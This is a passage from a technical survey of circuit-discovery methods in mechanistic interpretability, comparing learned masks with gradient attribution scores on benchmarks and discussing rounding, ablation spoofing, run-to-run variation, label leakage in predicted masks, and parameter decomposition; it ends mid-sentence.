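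Li and Janson also found that UGS did better than hard concrete masks over edges, which suggests that the sampling method matters and not just the use of a mask. However, their hard concrete version lacked Edge Pruning's extra component masks and edge-count target, so the result does not show that UGS is better than Edge Pruning.

Together, the two studies show that learned masks beat ACDC and the simplest gradient score. They don't show whether learned masks beat a better gradient score, because neither study included EAP-IG, which appeared in the same year.

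### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which allows a wider comparison. Its circuit track covers four models and four kinds of task: indirect object identification, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. Its measure of circuit faithfulness is the logit difference between the right answer and the answer to a matched prompt, scaled so that the full model scores 1 and a fully ablated one scores 0. If f(k) is the faithfulness of a circuit that keeps a fraction k of the edges, the two overall scores are

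CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk  and  CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

As in the tests of GIM, a high CPR means the circuits perform well on the task, and a low CMD means they closely match the full model. In practice, Mueller and colleagues measure f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and join the points with straight lines.

UGS, the learned mask in the comparison, needed too much memory for the two larger models, so it has results for only three combinations of model and task. The last column of the table shows the area under the curve for a small network trained to contain a known circuit.

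| Method | CMD, GPT-2 small, indirect objects | CMD, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, indirect objects | CMD, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGS | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending prompts | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Exact ablation of single edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
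| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

UGS matched the gradient methods on GPT-2 small but did clearly worse than all three on multiple choice. The mask may have had too few examples to learn from, because that task has only 110 training questions. Each of its test sets has only 50. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the prompt-blending version of EAP-IG is the best method on average for both scores. Bayat Makou and colleagues also describe EAP-IG as generally the strongest automated method on the benchmark.

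EAP-IG also runs on the larger models. Its CMD on Llama-3.1 8B was 0.01 for indirect object identification and 0.00 for arithmetic, but 0.14 for multiple choice, 0.11 for the easier science questions and 0.22 for the harder ones. Plain EAP did better on multiple choice (0.09) and the harder science questions (0.18), so averaging gradients doesn't always help.

These results are compatible with those of 2024, despite appearing to contradict them, because the benchmark gives very little weight to small circuits. The integral runs evenly over the fraction of edges kept, so circuits with between half and all of the edges account for half of the score. Even failing completely on every circuit with less than 2% of the edges would add less than 0.02 to the CMD. The GPT-2 circuits that gave the strongest evidence for learned masks had about 1.2% of the edges, and the CodeLlama circuits were smaller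 than the benchmark's smallest size. Learned masks may be better only for very small circuits.

The scoring may also disadvantage UGS. Mueller and colleagues gave each edge or component an importance score and built circuits from those scores. A gradient score ranks all the edges, whereas mask training is set up for one circuit size and pushes most mask entries close to 0 or 1. The order within each group may mean little, but it determines which edges are in circuits of other sizes.

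### Networks with known circuits

A second kind of test compares the circuit a method finds with a known one, without scoring the circuit by its output. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers to compute their answers with a chosen circuit. During training, they penalised any change in the output when they replaced the activation of a component outside that circuit. They ran five methods on 16 of the networks and compared how well each identified the circuit's edges, measured by area under the curve.

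ACDC did significantly better than component masks, edge masks and plain EAP. A randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen component-mask score about 74% of the time. ACDC and EAP-IG did not differ significantly, and neither did EAP-IG and edge masks. The gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because training had continued until every answer was right. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the small gradients worsened the results of the masks and plain EAP, which both depend on gradients. EAP-IG also depends on gradients but is less affected by saturation.

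The edge masks in this test were adapted from subnetwork probing, not Edge Pruning or UGS. A later result is more favourable to learned masks. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to score each edge from features of the transformer's weights. They sampled masks from these scores, ran the transformer with them, and trained the scoring network to preserve the original output. The median area under the curve across 16 test cases was 0.950, which was competitive with ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and the older masks, but Tan and colleagues do not claim that any method is the best.

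They also trained a graph neural network on other models whose circuits were known and had it predict the circuits of new models. Its median was 0.946, almost the same as for the sampled masks. This approach needs examples of correct circuits, which exist only for artificial networks.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 72% of EAP's errors on the same benchmark, and 75% of EAP-IG's, were missing edges. EAP-IG missed 1.65 edges per network on average and wrongly added 0.54. CircuitLasso, which learns a circuit under a sparsity penalty, wrongly added fewer (0.44) but missed more (1.90), so it made slightly more errors in total. A penalty on the number of edges can remove real edges along with spurious ones.

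### Combining gradient scores with masks

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still treats attribution and mask optimisation as separate approaches, but several groups have combined them because their weaknesses are complementary. Gradient scores can rule out edges that hardly matter with little compute, and mask training can then choose among the rest.

In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) searched for indirect object identification circuits in GPT-2 small by running EAP with a generous threshold and then applying Edge Pruning to the edges it kept. The final circuits all had about 6% of the edges.

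| Method | Logit difference | KL divergence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3.13 | not reported | 4 s |
| Edge Pruning | 3.48 | 0.190 | 2,921 s |
| EAP, then Edge Pruning | 3.42 | 0.188 | 1,579 s |

The combination took 46% less time than Edge Pruning and was about equally faithful. It also kept four S-inhibition heads, which stop the name movers from copying the repeated name. EAP on its own gave these heads low scores and did not recover all of them at high sparsity. This result covers only one task and one small model, and Gu and colleagues had not tuned the EAP threshold. A threshold that is too strict can remove edges the circuit needs, and mask training cannot restore them.

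Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept all the edges but started Edge Pruning from a mask based on EAP-IG scores, so edges with high scores began with a high chance of staying. Training took 1,000 steps, compared with 3,000 in the original GPT-2 experiments. They also averaged the scores of several methods. The table gives CPR first and CMD second, on the benchmark's private test set.

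| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect objects | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, indirect objects | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 1.89 / 0.02 | 1.73 / 0.01 | 1.15 / 0.05 |
| Edge Pruning started from EAP-IG | 2.37 / 0.03 | 1.71 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.07 |
| Average of three gradient scores | 2.11 / 0.02 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 0.79 / 0.07 |
| Average of all four | 2.43 / 0.03 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 1.19 / 0.04 |

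Mask training raised the average CPR from 1.59 to 1.75, but almost all of this gain came from GPT-2 small. CMD was slightly worse in all three cases. This is surprising because Edge Pruning trains its mask to match the full model's output, which is closer to what CMD measures. One likely reason is that Mondorf and colleagues chose ten training settings to minimise CMD minus CPR on validation data. CPR varied much more than CMD, so the choice probably depended mostly on CPR.

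The mask also needed gradients to fit the benchmark, because a mask value measures how much an edge matters but not whether it helps or hurts the right answer. The sign came either from EAP-IG or from the gradient of the trained mask.

Their entry was part of a public competition in 2025, in which three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the results. It lists weaker EAP-IG scores for these three combinations than the table above, with CMDs of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.08. These match the scores that Mondorf and colleagues give for the public test set, but the submissions' scores are from the private set, so the comparison makes the submissions look somewhat better than they were.

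Another team improved on EAP-IG without learning a mask. It dropped edges whose scores changed sign between samples of the training data and chose the remaining edges more carefully. For Llama-3.1 8B on indirect object identification, this raised CPR from 2.08 to 2.39 with no change in CMD. On multiple choice it raised CPR from 1.05 to 1.22, but CMD worsened from 0.14 to 0.45. Some of the weakness of gradient methods may therefore come from how people turn scores into a circuit, not from the scores themselves. Edin and colleagues' GIM also raised CPR without a mask.

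### Pruning at several levels at once

Edge masks treat a head or an MLP as a single unit, even if only a few of its neurons matter. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) trained hard concrete masks for whole blocks, heads and individual neurons in one run. Removing a block removes everything inside it. Each level has its own penalty so that training does not discard the largest units first.

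On the pronoun task, the circuit kept 3 of GPT-2 small's 12 MLPs and 37 of its 144 heads, and removed 96.4% of the hidden MLP neurons. Haider and colleagues converted their circuits to equivalent numbers of edges to compare them with those from edge methods. All the circuits in the table have 3% to 7% of the edges.

| Task | EAP: KL / heads | Edge Pruning: KL / heads | Several levels: KL / heads |
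|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 2.447 / 116 | 0.360 / 41 | 0.600 / 21 |
| Year ranges | 0.086 / 113 | 0.039 / 74 | 0.006 / 28 |
| Gendered pronouns | 0.148 / 106 | not run | 0.490 / 37 |

The new method always kept the fewest heads. It had the lowest divergence on year ranges, but Edge Pruning did better on indirect object identification and EAP did better on pronouns. On pronouns, a plain gradient score clearly gave a more faithful circuit than a learned mask, although it needed almost three times as many heads.

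On indirect object identification, EAP's logit difference was −0.18 with 3.3% of the edges, much worse than the 3.13 Gu and colleagues obtained with it using about 6%. The two studies used different prompts, but EAP's ranking on this task seems to work down to a certain circuit size and then fail abruptly. This would explain why EAP is more useful for initial pruning than for choosing the final circuit.

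The masks also keep different heads. The four S-inhibition heads that the hybrid method kept are in the eighth and ninth layers. The multi-level circuit has no heads from the second layer to the ninth, yet its logit difference is 3.20, slightly higher than the full model's 3.18. The replacement activations may still indicate which position holds the repeated name, in which case the circuit would not need those heads. A circuit can therefore score well on a task even if it leaves out heads that the full model uses for it.

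### Time, memory and examples

Bhaskar and colleagues measured how cost changes with the number of training examples. Each entry gives the KL divergence and the running time on one H100 GPU, for circuits with 3.4% of the edges on the 30-template task:

| Method | 200 examples | 400 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92, 18,783 s | 0.88, 40,759 s | not run |
| EAP | 3.47, 21 s | 3.66, 43 s | 3.78, 12,260 s |
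| Edge Pruning | 0.25, 2,756 s | 0.22, 2,931 s | 0.20, 3,042 s |

Edge Pruning takes about the same time however many examples it uses, because the number of training steps is fixed. It always processes about 96,000 prompts, so with 200 examples it goes through each one about 480 times. It does well with few examples, and having 500 times as many lowers the divergence only from 0.25 to 0.20.

With 200 examples, EAP took 21 seconds, Edge Pruning took 46 minutes, and ACDC took more than five hours. EAP-IG would take under two minutes. With 100,000 examples, Edge Pruning was about four times as fast as EAP, probably because its program was written more efficiently, since EAP needs no more passes through the network for each prompt. The comparison at 200 examples is more useful because EAP's circuits did not improve with more.

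Memory figures also depend on the implementation. For batches of 32 prompts on GPT-2 small, Haider and colleagues report 6.3 GB for their multi-level masks, 33 GB for Edge Pruning and 73 GB for EAP. By a rough calculation, storing all of EAP's activation differences and gradients for 64-token prompts takes about 4 GB, so the method itself doesn't require most of the 73 GB. The memory saving from component masks depends less on the implementation, because they let all later components share one residual stream.

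Edge masks take a lot of compute to train on large models. Each CodeLlama circuit took 32 H100 GPUs about 35 hours, or roughly 1,100 GPU-hours, and every new task or circuit size requires another training run. Gradient methods score each prompt separately before averaging, so they can also show which parts matter for a single prompt, whereas a mask trained on a task shows this only for the task as a whole.

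### Are the comparisons fair?

Edge Pruning and UGS learn masks by minimising KL divergence from the full model under ablation, and the 2024 studies evaluated the resulting circuits largely by the same measure. Testing on separate prompts guards against overfitting to the training prompts, but not against overfitting to the measure itself. Plain EAP, by contrast, cannot use KL divergence to score edges.

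This objection is weaker for ACDC, which also keeps or removes each edge based on its effect on KL divergence. Edge Pruning and UGS still found much smaller circuits of equal faithfulness, so their advantage over ACDC must come from a better search. Edge Pruning also did better than both rivals on measures it was not trained on, such as the logit difference on three tasks and the gap in probability between right and wrong years on the fourth.

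Bhaskar and colleagues also removed single edges from the full model and from the circuit, and compared the damage. Edges that mattered to the full model mattered to the circuit too, and the two effects were almost proportional. Some edges mattered only in the circuit, perhaps because it lacked the full model's backups. The researchers therefore advise confirming any finding from a circuit on the full model.

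A more serious worry is that training the masks can assemble a new circuit from the network's parts. Conmy and colleagues ran their three methods on "reset" networks, which lack the trained network's ability to do the task. Component masks with a zero baseline could still reduce the divergence there, and masks with corrupted activations could too, to a lesser extent. They concluded that these masks were somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist. Michel and colleagues' gradient score with a zero baseline was too, so the problem is not unique to learned masks.

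Present evidence favors an edge mask for finding a very small circuit that reproduces a model's output on varied prompts, preferably after removing only the edges with very low gradient scores. For circuits with more than a few percent of the edges, EAP-IG does about as well with a small fraction of the compute. The evidence is weakest at around 1% of the edges, where learned masks have their best results, because those results come from comparisons with plain EAP and circuits of that size barely affect the benchmark's averages.

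## What errors do learned masks make?

Learned masks avoid the error of extrapolating from a single slope because training runs the network with many components ablated. They can still produce a misleading circuit, for example because of rounding the mask or the choice of ablation baseline.

### Rounding the mask

Most masks contain fractions during training, but a circuit contains only 0s and 1s. Suppose an entry in a hard concrete mask ends training at log α = −1.5. With the noise off and the usual settings, its value is 0.12, so the component supplies 12% of its activation and the baseline supplies the rest. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* keeps every component whose mask entry is more likely to be nonzero than zero, which at these settings means log α above −1.6, so this component enters the circuit at full strength. The rule from Voita and colleagues, which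 requires log α above 0, would remove it.

A small nonzero mask value can also let a lot of information through. With a constant baseline b, the blended activation at m = 0.1 is 0.1a + 0.9b. A later layer that subtracts 0.9b and multiplies by 10 recovers a exactly. *DiNTS* (2021), a paper on designing networks for medical images, describes a similar problem with mixtures of operations. An operation with a small weight can still change the output considerably, so discarding it can make the final network behave differently from the trained one.

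*Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) divides this kind of error into three parts. It studies networks that learn a mixture of logic gates at each position and then keep only the most likely gate. For masks, the equivalent parts are:

- the training gap, which is the loss of the trained fractional mask minus that of the best fractional mask
- the relaxation gap, which is the loss of the best fractional mask minus that of the best 0-or-1 mask, and is never positive
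- the discretisation gap, which is the change in loss when one rounds the trained mask

The three errors add up to the difference between the final circuit and the best possible one. Rounding can therefore raise the loss and still give the best possible circuit. In the earlier example with damage (1 − m)² and a penalty of 0.5 · m, training settles at m = 0.75, with a total of 0.44. Rounding up raises the total to 0.5, but that is still the best 0-or-1 solution, because removing the component would bring the total to 1. Rounding can do harm when two backups can each produce the output alone. If each has a 40% chance of staying, the average output is 0.64, but a threshold of 0.5 removes both and the output falls to 0.

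The training settings affect how many entries remain undecided:

- **Temperature.** At log α = 0, 66% of draws are fractions when the temperature is 2/3, 38% when it is 1/3 and 12% when it is 0.1. A lower temperature brings training closer to the final circuit, but only the fractional draws carry gradients from the damage.
- **Learning rate.** Li and Janson use rates between 0.01 and 0.15 with Adam, an optimiser that usually moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate in one step. Moving log α from 0 to 5 therefore takes at least about 500 steps at the lowest rate and 33 at the highest. A low rate can leave entries undecided, while a high one can settle them on the basis of a few noisy gradients.
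- **Penalty weight.** In the example above, a penalty of 0.1 · m leaves the entry at 0.95, and a penalty of 0.9 · m leaves it at 0.55.

Most measurements of the gap come from outside circuit research. *Learning Compact Boolean Networks* (2026) measures it as an image classifier's accuracy before rounding minus its accuracy afterwards. Rounding some layers during training, so that the rest could adapt, reduced the gap. Increasing the number of rounded layers from one to five out of six reduced it further. The gap is probably modest for circuits in GPT-2 small, since Li and Janson found that adding undecided edges to their hard concrete circuits rarely changed performance.

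Another option is to round every sampled mask during training, as *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) does with the straight-through estimator. The network then always runs with a real circuit, but the gradient is biased. Uniform gradient sampling (UGS), which leaves few mask entries undecided, did better than Li and Janson's hard concrete masks. Li and Janson also ran Edge Pruning on its own test settings, where it did no better than those masks, so UGS is probably at least as good as Edge Pruning.

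One can check for a rounding error by comparing the KL divergence of the trained mask with that of the rounded circuit on new prompts, at several thresholds. This error makes circuits worse, but published results for rounded circuits already include it, so they do not overstate how good the circuits are.

### Noisy gradients and local optima

Even with perfect rounding, training may settle on a poor circuit. Li and Janson point out that adding an edge can make a circuit's output less faithful, so the damage may not fall steadily as the circuit grows. They start every edge at the same value because random starting values gave worse circuits that stayed too close to those values.

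Training can easily remove components that work only in combination. Suppose the damage is 1 − m₁m₂ and the penalty for keeping each component is 0.3. The total of damage and penalties is 0.6 if both are kept and 1 if both are removed. If training keeps them with probabilities θ₁ and θ₂, the slope of the expected total with respect to θ₁ is 0.3 − θ₂. Both probabilities rise if they start above 0.3 and fall to zero if they start below it. If both start at 0.73, training correctly keeps both components. But if the penalty is 0.8 at first, both probabilities fall, and once they are below 0.3, reducing the penalty to 0.3 doesn't make them rise again.

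In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) found this kind of problem in a method that selects input features. A strong penalty early in training could trap the method in a poor solution. They reached a lower final loss by increasing the penalty with the square of the training time, so that it was a quarter of its final value halfway through training. The gradual schedules of Cao and colleagues and of Edge Pruning may help for the same reason.

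Repeating the training with several random seeds can reveal the problem. If the final losses differ noticeably at the same circuit size, some runs got stuck. Another check is to remove each kept edge and restore each removed edge, one at a time, to see whether any change lowers the total. This check would miss the pair in the example, because restoring either component alone does not lower the total.

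### Deletion and spoofing

A mask can also keep the wrong components because of what replaces the ones it removes. Li and Janson distinguish two ways an ablation can damage the output. Deletion removes information that the component carried about the input, while spoofing introduces false information through the replacement. The replacement may make the network process the input as if it were a different one, or it may conflict with the intact components and produce activations that never occurred in training.

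Suppose a classifier has two possible inputs, one for each label, and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. If an ablation only removes the component's information, the best the classifier can do is give each label a probability of 50%, for a KL divergence of log 2, or about 0.69. If the ablation instead inserts the component's activation from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 100%, and the divergence is infinite. Both ablations remove the same information, so all the additional damage comes from spoofing.

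Optimal ablation reduces spoofing by replacing a component's activation with the constant c* that minimises g(c), the average loss over all inputs when the activation is set to c. The loss is the divergence from the full model's output.

No other replacement that is independent of the input can do better. Let R be such a replacement, either a constant or a random value. Since R is independent of the input, knowing that R = c tells us nothing about which input we have, so the average loss in that case is g(c). Averaging over all values of R gives

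E[g(R)] ≥ g(c*)

because g is never smaller than g(c*). This covers zero, mean and resample ablation. It does not cover counterfactual ablation, whose replacement comes from a matched prompt and so depends on the input. In practice, gradient descent starting from the mean finds only an approximation of c*.

Li and Janson measured all these losses for the 144 heads and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. The third column shows the median component's optimal-ablation loss as a share of its loss under each baseline.

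| Baseline | Average loss | Optimal-ablation loss as a share | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, spoofing accounts for about 89% of the loss under zero ablation, 67% under mean ablation and 82% under resample ablation. The true shares may be higher, because even the best constant can mislead later layers if the component normally carries exact information about the input.

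The effect on whole circuits depends on the prompts. With resample ablation, a UGS circuit had a loss of 1.779 on indirect object identification but only 0.056 on year ranges. The year prompts all share one template, while the indirect object prompts follow several, so a resampled activation often comes from a sentence with a different structure. Counterfactual prompts avoid such mismatches but are hard to construct when the relevant change adds a word, as from "Paris is a city" to "Paris is not a city".

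The choice of baseline can change how good a circuit looks. Under mean, resample or counterfactual ablation, UGS found circuits for indirect object identification that were smaller than the hand-found one and had 84–85% less loss. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss. The hand-found circuit looks poor under the usual baselines largely because of the values that replace the rest of the network.

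### Can a learned constant hide damage?

One could object that training the constants repairs the network. With enough freedom, the constants might make almost any circuit perform the task. Li and Janson's method trains about 19,000 numbers for GPT-2 small, since it uses one constant for each component and the same one at every token position.

Li and Janson tested this by training the constants for 200 batches on random circuits, with 400–500 edges for indirect object identification and 200–300 for year ranges. The random circuits reached average losses of 2.723 and 0.900, compared with 0.176 and 0.029 for UGS circuits trained for the same time. On the first task, random circuits had a loss of 4.529 under mean ablation, so learned constants do help them, but not nearly enough to explain the good results. A smaller test suggested that longer training would not help random circuits much.

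The test shows that constants can't rescue every circuit, but a search doesn't produce random circuits. It optimizes edges and constants together, so it may find a combination that activates a mechanism the full network doesn't use on these inputs. Li and Janson acknowledge this possibility but think it unlikely for complex tasks, because dormant mechanisms would waste capacity. The backup name movers in their own test case give some reason to doubt this. A stronger test would train the mask and constants together on a network that can't do the task, as Conmy and colleagues did for masks alone.

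Evaluating the finished circuit under several baselines can reveal spoofing. If optimal ablation gives a much lower loss than the other baselines, their replacement values caused most of the harm from excluding components. If a circuit works only with its learned constants, it needs to be tested on the full model before one can say that the model uses it. Hadad and colleagues offer a stricter check, a proof that a circuit stays faithful for every replacement value in a continuous range.

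### Different runs, different circuits

A circuit can pass all these checks and still be only one of many. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied how circuits vary when the task stays the same. Their prompts contain five random words, a target word, ten more random words, then the first five again. The model has to produce the target. They drew the words from four groups, ranging from rare to common, and a control group that mixed all four. For each combination of five Pythia models and five word groups, they created three independent sets of prompts and ran ACDC on each set, producing 75 circuits.

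The table shows the overlap between pairs of circuits, meaning the number of edges in both divided by the number in either. The last two columns show how much accuracy rose when the researchers started with the edges common to all five groups and added edges that ACDC selected for only one group.

| Model | Overlap, same group | Overlap, different groups | Gain on the edges' own group | Gain on other groups |
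|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 |

Circuits for different groups overlap slightly less than circuits for the same group, but this is weak evidence that the model handles rare and common words differently. Edges specific to one group help the others almost as much, and 87–93% of these edges appeared in only one of the three runs for their group. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of edges recurred in all three runs for a group, yet circuits worked about equally well on the prompts from another run. In every model above 70M parameters, edges selected for at least three of the five groups alone recovered nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy.

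Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on the first token. In the six models where ablation confirmed that the two rules used different components, circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for circuits for different rules. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. On subject–verb agreement, the second of the language tasks, the circuits again differed but worked across groups.

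Most of the variation between these circuits therefore comes from the search, although it depends on the model having edges that can largely replace one another. Small changes in the prompts altered which of these edges ACDC selected. The results don't show that the model contains several independent mechanisms. Removing all the edges of any one circuit from the full model reduced accuracy to 0.44% or less. If the model had another complete copy of the mechanism elsewhere, it should still have performed the task.

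Some differences are not artefacts of the search. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite Franco and colleagues, who found that different prompt templates for indirect object identification gave systematically different circuits. Those templates differed in structure as well as wording.

Bayat Makou and colleagues did not test learned masks, but Edge Pruning circuits also vary with the random seed. The best check is to run the search at least three times, test each circuit on the other runs' prompts, and keep the edges that most runs select. This raised accuracy by about five percentage points in the Pythia models. Restoring only the selected edges during testing is also important. Restoring every outgoing edge of a selected component raised the accuracy of the edges common to all groups by 22 to 85 percentage points, so a very incomplete circuit could look nearly faithful.

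### Masks that encode the answer

The masks described so far are the same for every input in a task. A second network can instead be trained to predict a mask for each input. This makes explanations more specific, but the mask itself can then carry information about the answer.

De Cao and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, predicted masks over input tokens to avoid a different problem, which they call hindsight bias. Suppose a model must determine whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. If the answer is yes, a search for the smallest sufficient input might keep a single 8 and mask everything else. The model would still answer yes, even though it had to process the other digits to establish that they were unnecessary. They therefore trained a small network on many inputs to predict masks from the model's hidden layers, rather than searching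 separately for each input.

Masking a token does not necessarily remove its influence. Li and Janson point out that De Cao and colleagues replace masked tokens with a learned vector that differs for each input, so the vector carries information about the token it replaces. A later method by Schlichtkrull and colleagues uses the same replacement for every input, but it still predicts the mask from the values that the mask may hide. The output can therefore depend on those values through the decision to mask them.

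Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed how serious this can be when a selector, which chooses the input features, trains together with a predictor, which sees only those features. On images of handwritten digits, an earlier method called L2X reached 96% accuracy from a single pixel per image. A pixel's value contains too little information about the digit to explain that accuracy. Instead, the selector recognises the digit and picks a pixel whose position stands for it, and the predictor learns the code. They also proved that if the input fully determines the answer and there are at least as many features as classes (here, 784 pixels and ten digits), the best solution for such a pair never selects more than one feature.

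In a similar error, the mask leaves out features that determine which other features matter. Ellinson and colleagues give the example of a café whose profit depends on hot chocolate sales in cold weather and iced drink sales in warm weather. Temperature matters every day, but the selector can leave it out because selecting iced drink sales already shows that the day is warm.

Circuit research usually keeps the network frozen, so the network cannot learn a code in this way, but the mask can still control its output. Suppose one head always adds 2 to the logit difference in favour of "John" and another always subtracts 2, whatever the prompt. A mask network that takes the prompt as input can keep the first head when the answer is "John" and the second when it is "Mary". The output is right every time, although neither head has information about the answer.

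To detect encoded answers, Jethani and colleagues train a separate predictor on random masks that keep each feature with probability ½, regardless of the input. This predictor cannot learn the code, so if it is much less accurate on the selected features than the original predictor, the mask was encoding the answer. Retraining a predictor on the selector's own masks would not detect this, because the new predictor could learn the same code. For a frozen network, one can apply the mask learned for a prompt whose answer is "John" to a prompt whose answer is "Mary". If the output switches to "John", the mask is at least partly determining the output.

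Later methods are designed to prevent the problem during training. REAL-X, also from Jethani and colleagues, trains the predictor on random masks before training the selector. This is difficult for the predictor because the number of possible subsets grows exponentially with the number of features. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) proposes selecting features step by step without access to the full input, so the selector cannot infer the answer from features it has not chosen.

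Ellinson and colleagues train both networks together but replace hidden features with random draws from each feature's distribution, so no fixed value marks a feature as hidden. A predictor could still detect draws that do not fit the other features, but only after learning how the features normally vary together. They found no encoding in their experiments, even with highly correlated features. Those experiments tested input features, which are far fewer than the edges or subcomponents of a language model.

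## How can importance be predicted for each input?

Using one mask for every prompt suits narrow tasks but not ordinary text, where most components matter only occasionally. Suppose removing a component increases KL divergence by 5 on 1% of inputs and has no effect on the rest, so the average increase is 0.05. If the penalty for each component kept is 0.1, a single mask removes this component even for the inputs that depend on it, and if the penalty is 0.01, the mask keeps it even for the 99% that don't. Under either penalty, deciding separately for each input would keep the component only where it is needed.

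Training a new mask for every input would take far too long and would bring back the hindsight bias that De Cao and colleagues described. A second network can predict the masks instead, but only if it cannot use them to encode the answer.

### Why the components may have to be learned

Predicting a mask over heads or neurons is of little use if every input needs all of them. A small network that Elhage and colleagues designed in 2022, the toy model of superposition, shows how this can happen. It computes

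x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network has to reproduce five inputs, each of which is on only 5% of the time, but its hidden layer has just two units. Training typically arranges the five columns of W as the corners of a regular pentagon. Almost every input then uses both hidden units, so neither unit can go.

Splitting the matrix works better. When only the third input is on, the network multiplies every column of W except the third by zero, so the other four columns have no effect at this step. If the columns have length 1, the outputs for the other four inputs each receive 31% or −81% of the third input's signal, but the bias and the ReLU remove most of this interference. The natural components are therefore five rank-one matrices, each containing one column of W.

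Standard matrix factorisations could not find these pieces, as Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. Singular value decomposition, for example, returns at most two, because W has rank 2. Finding all five requires information about how the network uses W on different inputs.

### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), treats all the weights of a network as one long vector θ. It looks for vectors P₁, P₂ and so on, each as long as θ, that add up to θ. A component can therefore span several layers. Training repeats four steps:

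1. Run the original network on a batch of inputs and compute the gradient of each output with respect to the weights.
2. Score every component on every input.
3. Keep the highest-scoring components, k per input on average over the batch.
4. Add the kept components together, run the network with these weights alone, and train them to reproduce the original output.

The score of component c on input x is

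A_c(x) = √( average over outputs o of ( ∇f_o(x) · P_c )² )

where ∇f_o is the gradient of output o with respect to θ. The dot product gives the rate at which the output changes as one begins to subtract P_c from the weights, apart from its sign. This is attribution patching with a zero baseline, applied to weights instead of activations.

Two more losses help train the components. One is the squared difference between their sum and θ, and the other is a simplicity penalty that favours low-rank components.

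Requiring the components to sum to θ is a weak constraint on its own, as a counterexample from Braun and colleagues shows. A decomposition could consist of small networks that each perform one task well but are unrelated to the original network's mechanisms, plus one last component equal to θ minus all the others. The components would sum exactly to θ, and any input would need only one of them, yet the decomposition would not explain how the original network works. Mechanistic faithfulness would rule this out, because partly switching on the leftover component would ruin the output. But checking every partial ablation is intractable, so Braun and colleagues used the gradient scores as a substitute.

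### How a wrong score trains the wrong component

In circuit discovery, a wrong gradient score misranks an edge, and exact ablation can correct the error later. In APD, the scores also determine which components are trained, so an error changes the components themselves.

Suppose the output is

y = 1 − exp(−5a) + 0.05b

where a and b are the amounts of components A and B that are on, both 1 in the intact network. A produces almost all of the output, but its effect has saturated. The gradient scores are 0.034 for A and 0.05 for B. With k = 1, APD keeps B, and the second run gives 0.05 instead of 1.043. Training then changes B to close the gap, while A gets no gradient from this loss.

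B can close the gap by gaining the weights that perform A's function. A must then lose those weights, because the components still have to add up to the original. If B gains all of them, its score rises to 0.084 and A's falls to zero, which makes the original mistake harder to reverse.

Choosing k was also difficult. One of Braun and colleagues' test networks computes 100 functions, each active on 1% of inputs, so an input needs one component on average. They used k = 1.28 so that there would almost always be enough components. In a batch of 256 inputs, this activates 328 components for about 256 active functions. The surplus led training to spread some functions over several components. Setting k = 1 reduced this spreading, but more components then combined two functions.

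APD also needs a great deal of memory, because each component is as large as the whole network.

### Stochastic parameter decomposition

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced both the gradient scores and k. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into subcomponents, the rank-one matrices u_c v_cᵀ. For a matrix of 50 by 1,000, a subcomponent takes 1,050 numbers to store instead of 50,000. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, as the pentagon requires. Each training step works as follows:
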